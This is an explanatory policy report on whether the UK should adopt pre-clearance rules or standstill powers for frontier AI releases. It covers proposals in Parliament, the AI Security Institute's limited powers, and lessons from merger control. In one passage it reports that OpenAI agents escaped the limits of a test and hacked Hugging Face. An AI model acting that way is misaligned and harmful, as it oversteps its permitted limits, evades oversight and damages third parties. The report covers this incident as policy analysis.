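# Mandatory pre-clearance or discretionary standstill powers for frontier AI releases in the UK

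## How do a pre-clearance rule and a standstill power differ?

Pre-clearance rules and standstill powers both let a government stop the release of a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) model. A pre-clearance rule bars developers from releasing certain models until a regulator approves them or a fixed period ends. Under a standstill power, developers can release models without approval, but the regulator can order a delay or suspension in a particular case. Regulators already approve new drugs and aircraft designs before sale, and competition authorities use versions of both designs when companies merge. The United Kingdom has neither for AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, gets access to a model before release only if the developer agrees.

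### Terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That standard rises as the technology advances, and a model that met it in 2023 would fall well short now. A developer facing a legal prohibition needs to know before launch whether it applies to its model, so a statute would need a firmer test, such as one based on the amount of computing used in training. A model that meets the statute's test is a covered model.

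Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to AI controls in the United States, considers two routes. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. A developer can switch off an API, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied, so releasing an open-weight model is in practice permanent.

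A statute would have to state whether a limited launch counts as a release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of US organisations. The statute would also have to address developers' internal use of a model, since staff and automated systems may use it for months before any customer does. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal use as a gap in British law separate from the lack of safety evidence before release.

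Notification means telling the regulator about a planned release, and does not by itself stop that release. Under a pre-clearance rule, it usually starts a time-limited review. Under a standstill power, it gives the regulator a chance to act before launch. However, a legislature could create a standstill power without a duty to notify, and the regulator might then learn of a model from the developer's announcement.

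### One model under each design

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to sell access to it from 1 May. It spends March running its own tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks, and adding safeguards. The dates and periods here are invented.

Under a pre-clearance rule, the developer must act first. It must work out whether the rule covers its model, and a mistake puts it in breach. It then files a notification on 1 April, with whatever evidence the statute requires. The regulator reviews the file, may test the model, and then approves the release, approves it with conditions or refuses it. In the strict version of the rule, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator decides. A milder version sets a waiting period, here 60 days from notification, after which the developer may launch if it has heard nothing. Such statutes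 often let the regulator pause this period while it waits for missing information, so the wait can be much longer than 60 days.

Under a standstill power, the regulator has to act first. In this example, the statute also requires notification on 1 April, so the regulator starts with the same knowledge as it would under a pre-clearance rule. To prevent the launch, it must gather evidence, conclude that the case meets the legal test for intervention, and issue an order, called a hold, before 1 May. Without a hold, the developer launches on the day it planned and doesn't need a reply from the regulator.

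| What the regulator does | Pure pre-clearance rule | Pre-clearance rule with a 60-day waiting period | Standstill power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds no serious danger by 20 April | Approves; launch on 1 May | Approves early; launch on 1 May | Makes no order; launch on 1 May |
| Finds a serious danger by 20 April | Refuses; no launch | Refuses; no launch | Issues a hold; no launch while it lasts |
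| Does nothing at all | Launch stays unlawful, with no end date | Launch becomes lawful on 1 June | Launch is lawful on 1 May |
| Finds a serious danger on 10 May | Refuses; the public never had the model | Refuses; the public never had the model | The public has had the model for nine days; the regulator can suspend access if the statute reaches launched models |

A pre-clearance rule and a standstill power lead to much the same result if the regulator decides before the planned launch. They differ when the regulator has not decided by then, whether because it is short of staff, unsure or unaware of the model. In that case, a pure pre-clearance rule blocks the launch and a standstill power allows it, while a waiting period blocks it for a time and then allows it.

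Under a pre-clearance rule, a developer that launches a covered model without clearance breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. A prosecutor would need to prove only that the model was covered and had not been approved. Under a standstill power, the same launch is lawful unless a hold is in force.

### Five features that can vary separately

By definition, the two designs differ only in their default, which is the legal status of a launch until an official makes a decision. A pure pre-clearance rule forbids the launch by default, while a standstill power permits it. With a waiting period, the default changes from forbidden to permitted on a date known in advance. Four other features tend to accompany the default, but a legislature can set each of them independently.

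The trigger is the event that brings the restraint into force. A pre-clearance rule takes effect because of a fact about the model, such as the amount of computing used to train it, and no official has to judge whether the model is dangerous first. An official triggers a standstill power by judging that a legal test is met, for instance that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of serious harm. A statute can also let the regulator call in a model, which means opening a review of one that nobody had a duty to submit. The developer has to wait during the review only if the default rule or a separate hold requires it.

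Legislators must also choose who has to produce the evidence. Under what Mark and Scher call approval regulation, companies must demonstrate safety through extensive testing, threat modelling and analysis before they receive permission to market a product. This definition combines a default (no release without permission) with a burden of proof (the developer must show that the model is safe), but a law can include one without the other. A legislature could forbid launch during a review and still require the regulator to prove danger before refusing, as some merger laws do. It could also attach a heavy evidence duty to a standstill power, by letting the regulator demand test results from every developer and keep a hold in place until it receives a satisfactory answer. The burden of proof matters most when nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous, because the side that carries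 the burden then loses.

The default does not determine how long the restraint lasts either. A pre-clearance rule with a 20-day wait restrains a developer for less time than a six-month hold. Who has to act to end the restraint matters more than its length. If a hold expires after 30 days unless renewed, the regulator has to act to keep it in place. If the hold continues until the developer satisfies the regulator, the developer is in nearly the same position as under a pure pre-clearance rule, except that the regulator had to justify the order at the start.

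The two also differ after launch. A pre-clearance rule applies once, at release. If testers discover a new danger a month later, the regulator needs some further power, such as the right to withdraw its approval. A standstill power can cover launched models if the statute provides for it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, records that the US government issued a directive in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic kept that model's weights on its own systems, so it could cut off access. If it had published them, an order could have stopped it from distributing more copies but could not have recovered those already downloaded. The Commons committee accordingly listed safeguards for irreversible release and the power to halt deployment as separate gaps.

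### Testing, licensing and recall

Mandatory testing is one of several legal tools that resemble these designs but have different effects. It requires a developer to give a government tester access to its model before release, so the government learns what the model can do, but the developer may launch it whatever the tests show. The United States had a voluntary version in 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a US government office access to their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. The Next Web reported that the arrangement had no basis in statute and gave the government no power to block a release. A law that made the testing compulsory would guarantee access but would not add that power.

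The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but declined to rule out a statutory version, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A statutory duty could require only testing, with the developer supplying the model by a certain date and then free to launch on schedule. If the developer must instead wait for the testers to finish, the duty is in effect a pre-clearance rule, because slow testing delays the launch even if nobody has the right to refuse it. In a July 2026 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, distinguished between powers to compel access for testing, to set conditions for public release and to intervene when harm comes to light. It wanted a regulator to have all three, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says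 top research group* (2026).

Licensing is harder to distinguish from pre-clearance, because writers use the word for two different things. A developer licence applies to the company. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) cites a framework from the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would make licences conditional on a developer's programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Those are standing duties, so a regulator could grant such a licence once and let the holder launch successive models without asking again. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) also describes a deployment licence, which is a pre-clearance rule because a developer would need one to deploy each new frontier model widely.

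In the American aviation system that Mark and Scher describe, a type certificate approves the design of an aircraft, while a production certificate allows a manufacturer to build duplicates of an approved design. Clearance of an AI model resembles the type certificate. Anderljung and colleagues also consider a licence for development, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its developer deploys it. A pre-clearance rule or standstill power that covers only release would not prevent that.

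Recall removes a product that is already on the market. Users also lose access under a hold imposed after launch, but a hold is provisional and lasts while the regulator investigates. It ends when the regulator restores access or makes a final decision, such as a recall. A regulator with only a recall power could not stop a first release, even if the warning signs were clear.

### Where the UK starts

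A pre-clearance rule would require a public body to formally approve or reject every covered model, while a standstill power would require formal decisions only when the regulator chose to intervene. The institute that might do this work was founded as the AI Safety Institute, with an explicit statement that it was not a regulator. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) stated that the institute would not determine government regulation and would not be responsible for release decisions. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024) added that the institute's tests were not comprehensive assessments and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". The institute could not test every released model, so it chose among them by estimated risk, using inputs such as training compute and expected accessibility.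 Pre-clearance would therefore be a different job from the one the institute described.

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025 but did not change its legal position. It still tests models before and after release. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, found that the government had not legislated on the most powerful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used this power. AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that changing this would require legislation.

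Accounts differ on how much companies show the AI Security Institute. The institute advertises pre-deployment access to leading models and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts could be true, since each company chooses what to show.

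Events in September 2026 showed the limits of that arrangement. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), but Anthropic did not hand over Mythos 5.1. On 24 September news broke that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan quotes a senior American official who explained the request by saying that these were American companies. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. During that time, British ministers had no statutory power to demand the models or delay their release in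 the UK.

The Commons committee identifies two missing powers, one over access to models and one over their deployment. Parliament could grant either without the other. If AISI had only a right of access, it could examine every covered model but could not stop its release. A regulator that could stop releases but had no right of access would have to rely on whatever evidence developers chose to provide.

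## What has been proposed in the UK?

In 2026, MPs, peers and campaign groups proposed several ways to control the most powerful AI models, but none had become law by early December. Some would apply before a model's release, as a pre-clearance rule does, and others would let ministers or a regulator intervene case by case. The government's own measure, a clause in a cyber security bill, is the closest to becoming law but appears to do neither.

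### Testing and evaluation before release

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers under Keir Starmer worked on making pre-launch testing compulsory, but that work lapsed, and Andy Burnham's government inherited a voluntary system. A testing duty alone would have left developers free to launch on schedule.

Pressure for a statutory duty grew after several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister in September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether developers' own pre-deployment evaluations were robust enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*,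 2026). The agents escaped during testing, so a pre-clearance rule or standstill power that covered only release would not have applied to them.

Ten days after that letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators handle some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them. It also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that the committee wanted a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee's 20 recommendations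 included due diligence duties for developers.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights discusses pre-market evaluation and testing by regulators in its chapter on problems with existing protections. Its concern extends well beyond frontier models to harms that fairly ordinary systems can cause, including sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. A rule aimed at such harms would need a trigger based on how people use a system, whereas a rule for frontier models would more likely use computing power or measured abilities. A due diligence requirement would make developers produce evidence, but they could still launch without approval unless Parliament made a satisfactory evaluation a condition of sale.

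The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and would create monitoring and control powers. The ban goes much further than pre-clearance because developers could not seek approval, and it would apply during development, long before any launch. ControlAI also proposes a licensing system under which developers of the most powerful systems would need permission in advance. This is closer to pre-clearance, although a licence to develop a model takes effect earlier than clearance to release it.

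Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, was due to present the superintelligence bill to the Commons on 8 September. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill and that it was unlikely to become law. But the government was exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks.

### Emergency shutdown powers

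Other parliamentarians tried to add an AI power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential and digital services. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a new clause proposed in the Commons by June 2026, would have allowed ministers to receive "last-resort" powers over AI. It also provided for reports on the causes of AI emergencies. The reports would have had to consider hostile use by states and other groups, cyber-attacks by autonomous systems, and the development of systems that could escape human oversight.

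Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that peers made a similar demand in September, asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, including a "kill switch". The article's headline objection is that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. A shutdown order could protect the public from a dangerous model but also cut off businesses that had built their services on it.

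Both proposals are standstill powers that ministers could use only after finding an emergency. They are therefore poorly suited to uncertainty, the most common difficulty before a release. For example, AISI's testers might suspect that a model can help with serious cyber-attacks but need another month to find out. An ordinary standstill power could allow a short hold based on that suspicion, but the proposed powers might not, because nobody has yet shown that there is an emergency. The developer could then release the model before testing is finished.

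The Bill already provided for directions, which are orders to an organisation. An amendment from Baroness Lloyd of Effra in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes their use "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". Directions resemble holds in that an official issues them case by case. But the Bill is designed for the security of networks and information systems, and a model can be dangerous without threatening the security of a British network, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

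### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The most detailed parliamentary treatment of release controls came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials, as described in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It published *Guardrails for growth*, the first report of a longer inquiry, on 18 November.

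The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. Several, such as weak protection for whistleblowers and inadequate means of redress, have no direct connection with release. The first gap is that the UK has no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds. Without a threshold, a regulator would have no standard for approving a model under a pre-clearance rule or for issuing a hold under a standstill power. The committee held that the government must decide what level of risk is acceptable, and that it should be accountable to Parliament and informed by research in doing so.

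It also named three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when government and company safety assessments differ. The last is the strongest argument for a power to stop a release, because if AISI concludes that a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to launch it.

The committee lists the absence of safety evidence before release as a separate gap. Closing it would make developers responsible for producing that evidence, which is possible under either design. The committee also lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Without such verification, a regulator would judge each model largely on tests that the developer chose, ran and reported.

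The difficulty of verification came up again on 30 November, when Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, questioned the prime minister. According to his published transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. A law requiring evidence would therefore have to set how much the regulator and the public each see. Developers have good reasons to keep some security details from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

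The committee also found that the UK lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. These are closer to a standstill power than to pre-clearance, because someone has to decide to use them. "Restrict" could cover milder measures, such as limiting a model to vetted customers or requiring the developer to disable a feature. "Halt" suggests that the power should also apply to models already on the market. A regulator with both powers could respond in proportion to the evidence, but the developer could challenge its choice of measure.

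The committee also identifies a gap in safeguards for irreversible release. It notes that Chinese developers increasingly produce open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, any effective safeguard has to work before publication. That points to a pre-clearance rule for open weights, even if Parliament prefers a standstill power for everything else. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, however, because the committee acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. British law could penalise a company that does business in Britain, but it could not easily stop a foreign laboratory from posting weights on a foreign website.

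Evidence gathered before release also goes out of date. Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and alter their safeguards, and any of these changes can make a model more dangerous than the version the regulator examined. A pre-clearance rule must therefore define a material change, or a developer could get approval for a modest model and then upgrade it without further approval. If the definition is too broad, routine updates, including urgent security fixes, would have to wait for approval. A standstill power avoids this delay, but developers would still have to notify the regulator of changes in time for it to act. The law would also have to specify whether customers could keep using the old version during a reassessment.

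The committee does not expect release controls to be enough. It sets out five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Unlike pre-clearance or standstill powers, a duty to prevent harm leaves the launch decision with the developer and imposes consequences if the developer decides badly. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

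### The government's October clause

The government announced measures on AI risk on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry would follow.

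Critics thought the clause reached much further. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith wrote that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the regime through the Bill's category of critical suppliers. Smith also objected that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, and cited a study of delayed model launches as evidence that regulation already slows British access to models.

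The two accounts are compatible, since a clause with a narrow purpose can contain wide powers, and much would depend on the secondary legislation. But neither describes a power to forbid or delay a first release. On Smith's reading, the clause applies once a developer is connected to a regulated service, which might not happen until after launch. It could apply earlier if the developer's older models already supplied such a service. An order to test a new model might then delay its launch in practice, but that would not be a legal power to issue a hold. The Commons committee had said in October that it would assess the Bill's new protections, and its November report still listed model access and the power to halt deployment as gaps.

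The Bill had nearly finished its passage by early December. The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The wider Bill would require regulated organisations to give initial notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both would cover incidents that have already happened, so they would not give notice of a planned model release.

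The table compares the main proposals on the five features that distinguish release regimes. Several proposals exist only in outline, so their entries reflect the most natural reading.

| Proposal | Default for a launch | Trigger | Who produces the evidence | What ends the restraint | Models already launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing (Starmer government) | Permitted | A planned launch | The developer gives access and AISI tests | No restraint unless launch must wait for results | Outside a pre-launch duty |
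| Due diligence (human rights committee) | Permitted unless evaluation becomes a condition of sale | Supplying an AI system | Developer | No restraint in itself | Covered if the duty continues |
| Superintelligence ban (ControlAI) | Forbidden | The type of system | The state, to show that the ban applies | A change in the law | Covered |
| Emergency powers (MPs and peers) | Permitted | A minister's finding of an emergency | Minister | The end of the order | Covered |
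| Pre-release safety evidence (Commons committee) | Permitted once the developer has met the evidence duty | A planned release | Developer | Sufficient evidence | Covered only with a reassessment rule |
| Power to restrict or halt (Commons committee) | Permitted | An official decision | Regulator, unless the law shifts the burden | The end of the order | Covered |
| October clause (government) | Permitted | A link to a regulated service | Developer, if ordered to test | No restraint on release | Covered |

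Apart from the superintelligence ban, the proposals mostly leave releases lawful until someone intervenes. The Commons committee's call for safety evidence before release could most easily become a pre-clearance rule, but only if developers had to wait for a regulator to accept the evidence.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, opposes giving AISI legal powers, even though AISI has the technical staff that a regulator would need. The main objection is that these powers would damage developers' trust. Developers now show AISI unreleased models voluntarily, and they would probably become more guarded if the same testers could block a launch. Lawyers would review what engineers shared, and companies might hand over only what the statute required. Recruitment could suffer too, since researchers who want to study frontier models may not want to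 spend time on enforcement and appeals. If AISI had helped a developer improve a model's safeguards, it would also have to judge its own advice when deciding whether to approve the model.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts much of this. It attributes AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. It therefore proposes a separate regulator to make binding decisions, leaving AISI to test models.

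Separation solves only part of the problem. A new regulator would need AISI's findings to justify a refusal or a hold, and once developers knew this, they would have the same reason to be guarded with AISI. Parliament could limit what AISI may pass on, but the regulator would then know less about the models it was judging. The regulator could instead hire its own testers, but this would duplicate scarce skills and make the two bodies compete for staff. Voluntary cooperation is also less secure than people who make the trust argument assume. In September, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. A statutory right of access would guarantee a minimum, although companies might then share less beyond it.

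### International principles first

Burnham set out the government's position on 30 November, in the exchange with MPs that Byrne published. He quoted a letter he had received from AISI the day before, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. He then offered four principles. People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage risk. Governments and developers should aim to maximise AI's benefits while keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

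A standstill power would fit the first principle, and the third could support either a standstill power or mandatory pre-clearance, but none of the four requires a regulator's approval before release. Burnham intends to use them to start talks through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, and has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. That order makes some sense because the UK's most important suppliers are foreign, and a shared rule would bind companies that British law has little power over. It also leaves the UK's voluntary system in place during the talks. The Commons committee would work on an international agreement and domestic rules at the same time. It began taking evidence on a global AI safety convention in November, while recommending domestic measures for the short and medium term.

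## What has merger control shown about the two designs?

No government has used either design on AI models for long enough to judge it, but competition authorities have used both on company mergers for decades. Governments review mergers because rivals that combine may raise prices or stop improving their products. The European Union and the United States make companies report large mergers and wait before completing them. The UK lets companies complete mergers without seeking approval and relies on a regulator that can intervene.

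### How the EU and the US clear mergers

The EU Merger Regulation of 2004 requires pre-clearance based on the companies' turnover, or annual sales. The main test covers a merger if the companies have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million, unless each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same country. A second test, with lower figures, covers mergers that affect several countries. Companies can work out from their accounts whether they must notify, so nobody has to decide first whether the merger would do harm.

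Before the formal notification, the companies send a draft to the European Commission, which enforces the Regulation, and answer its questions. These talks may take a week or two in simple cases and many months in complex ones, according to Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*. The statutory time limits start only with the formal notification. In phase 1, the Commission has 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions, to clear the merger, clear it with conditions or open an in-depth review. That review, phase 2, lasts 90 working days, or up to 125 with extensions.

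Companies may not complete a merger covered by the EU Merger Regulation until the European Commission clears it. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as cleared, so the regime resembles a pre-clearance rule with a waiting period. The Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for completing early, but it can also let them complete before clearance if they show a good reason. According to its statistics, the Commission granted 140 such exemptions and issued 16 decisions imposing fines between September 1990 and May 2025. Some of those fines were for other breaches, such as supplying misleading information.

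Over the same period, companies notified 9,647 mergers to the Commission, and most only had to file a form and wait a short time. The Commission cleared 8,650, about 90%, in phase 1 without conditions and prohibited 33. Its influence went beyond prohibitions, because it cleared another 512 only after the companies agreed to changes, and companies withdrew 257 notifications, though not always because of its concerns. In 2025 it received 384 notifications and prohibited nothing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. It cleared 370 mergers that year, nine with conditions, and handled 88% of cases under a simplified procedure for mergers unlikely to cause harm (MLex, *EU Commission cleared 370 corporate deals in 2025*, 2026).

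The American system also uses a waiting period, usually 30 days. The agencies can extend it by demanding more documents, but to block a merger they must go to court, where the government bears the burden of proof. Significant US investigations that ended in 2025 took an average of 12.3 months from the announcement of the merger, according to the law firm Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*.

### How the UK intervenes

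In the UK, merging companies decide whether to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of their merger. The CMA can investigate a merger if the target's UK turnover is high enough or if the merger would give the companies at least a quarter of the supply of some product. It also watches for unreported mergers, and the Solicitors Journal calls its ability to investigate them a cornerstone of the voluntary regime. The CMA generally has four months to act after a merger closes or becomes public, whichever is later.

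The CMA can impose a hold, called an interim order, while it investigates a merger. In October 2026 it temporarily barred BT from combining operations with TalkTalk, a smaller broadband provider that BT was rescuing in a £400 million deal (Law360's *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe*). Such orders usually let the buyer own the target but require it to run the two businesses separately, so that the CMA can still split them up. The default becomes stricter if the case reaches phase 2, when the Enterprise Act 2002 forbids the buyer in an uncompleted merger from acquiring the target's shares without the CMA's consent.

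The CMA considered 881 mergers in 2025, according to its *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026). It investigated 39 at phase 1 and four at phase 2, and blocked one.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Closing forbidden until clearance or the deadline | Closing permitted |
| Caseload in 2025 | 384 notifications | 881 mergers considered, 39 formally investigated |
| Cleared without conditions | About 97% of cases in 2025 | 64% of 50 formal investigations, January 2024 to July 2025 |
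| Blocked in 2025 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit for phase 1 | 25 working days, or 35 with concessions | 40 working days |
| Limit for phase 2 | 90 working days, or up to 125 | 24 weeks, or up to 32 |

The UK clearance rate comes from Linklaters' *CMA Merger Outcomes* and includes four mergers that the CMA let through because the markets were too small to justify a full inquiry. The EU figure includes every harmless merger above the turnover thresholds, whereas the CMA dropped 96% of the mergers it considered in 2025 before any formal investigation, so the gap between 97% and 64% does not mean that the CMA is stricter. Both systems let nearly all mergers through, but EU companies must file and wait, while in the UK officials must find the mergers worth investigating.

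Even when a regulator selects cases carefully, many turn out to be false alarms. The Law Society's figures show 197 outcomes from phase 2, the in-depth stage of UK merger review, between 2005–06 and 2025–26. In 76 of them, or 39%, the authority cleared the merger unconditionally. Some of those reviews were worth doing, since the authority could not have known the answer without them. But a regulator with a standstill power over AI models should expect to impose needless holds, even if it acts only on cases that look suspicious.

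Discretion also lets enforcement change while the legal test stays the same. The law firm Slaughter and May calculates that the CMA found competition concerns in 63% of its phase 1 decisions in 2022–23 and 29% in 2024–25. The mix of mergers may explain part of that fall, but the economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) found that the CMA made fewer significant interventions in 2025 than in any of the previous 20 years, and that the level of merger activity did not explain the drop. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the government had replaced the CMA's chair early that year and told the authority to do more for growth. A regulator under a pre-clearance rule can also become more lenient, but it still has to receive and decide every covered case.

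### Why the UK kept voluntary notification

Ministers considered switching to the EU's design in 2011. *A Competition Regime For Growth* (2011), an impact assessment by the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, set out their two worries about the voluntary system. Some harmful mergers might escape review, and the authorities often reached the others late. Since 2004–05 the Office of Fair Trading, which then handled phase 1, had found 125 mergers that raised enough concern for an in-depth review. In 60 of those cases, the companies had already completed the merger. Undoing a completed merger is expensive, and the best remedy may no longer be available.

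The department compared two replacements. Full compulsory notification would have covered every merger where the target's UK turnover was above £5 million and the buyer's worldwide turnover was above £10 million. A hybrid would have required notification only if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, and would have let the authority call in smaller mergers using the share-of-supply test.

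The choice of threshold was difficult because many harmful mergers are small. The department had turnover data for 116 of the problem cases, and in 63 of them the target's turnover was below £70 million. Even a £5 million threshold would have missed 16. A low threshold would catch more of them but would also require filings for a great many harmless mergers. The department expected about 1,190 compulsory notifications a year under the full version, when the Office of Fair Trading was making about 88 merger decisions a year. The department estimated that a typical filing would cost £60,000 in legal fees and £9,000 in managers' time.

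| Best estimate per year | Hybrid | Full compulsory notification |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to business | £20m | £78m |
| Cost to the authority | £1.8m | £5.2m |
| Harmful mergers that the new threshold would exempt | None estimated | £37.2m |
| Savings for consumers from catching more harmful mergers | £15.5m | £77.5m |

On these figures, the full version would have cost about £43 million a year more than it saved, and the hybrid about £6 million more. Both results depend on how many harmful mergers the voluntary system was missing, which nobody knew. The department valued each additional harmful merger caught at about £31 million. For the full version, it assumed 2.5 extra catches a year, the midpoint between zero and five. Four a year would have covered the costs. In a 2007 study by the consultancy Deloitte, merger advisers' answers implied that the authorities missed about one problem merger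 for each one they found. The Office of Fair Trading thought that too high, because customers and rivals would have complained about so many harmful mergers. The department also left out the cost of delay, the cost of undoing completed mergers and any change in deterrence, so its totals are a rough guide at best.

Most respondents to the consultation opposed compulsory notification, and in 2012 the UK government kept the voluntary system. It reasoned that a compulsory regime with the same reach would need very low thresholds, which would burden business and be out of step with other countries. It also concluded that the hybrid would not solve the problem of late intervention, because most of the mergers that the authorities had reviewed after closing qualified under the share-of-supply test and could still have closed without notification under the hybrid.

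Ministers instead strengthened the CMA's interim powers, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover for companies that breach an order. They rejected an automatic freeze whenever the CMA opened an inquiry, arguing that it could discourage companies from notifying and encourage them to integrate quickly, before the CMA found out. AI developers would have a similar reason to keep quiet about a model if notifying the regulator were voluntary but automatically triggered a hold.

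Later governments have reached the same conclusion. In 2022 ministers again kept what Stevens & Bolton's *The government Competition & Consumer policy reform* calls the "voluntary and non-suspensory" regime. A consultation in January 2026 described the voluntary process as a "positive feature" of the UK system, according to Slaughter and May, and the government has since confirmed that it will stay (Akin's *Q2 2026* (2026)). The Competition Reform Bill, announced in May 2026, would clarify which mergers the CMA may investigate but would not make notification compulsory.

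Parliament has made exceptions, though. National security law requires approval for some acquisitions in sensitive sectors. Since January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required the few technology companies that the CMA designates as having "strategic market status" to report certain acquisitions before closing, then wait five working days. This gives the CMA time to decide whether to intervene and places little burden on anyone else. A law on frontier AI could apply similar rules to a small group of leading developers.

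### What happened when the US exempted smaller mergers

In February 2001, the US raised its main merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million, which let economists study what a regulator misses when companies no longer have to notify it. Companies merging below the new threshold no longer had to report the deal or wait, but harmful mergers were still illegal and the agencies could still challenge them. In effect, these mergers moved from a pre-clearance rule to a standstill power without notification.

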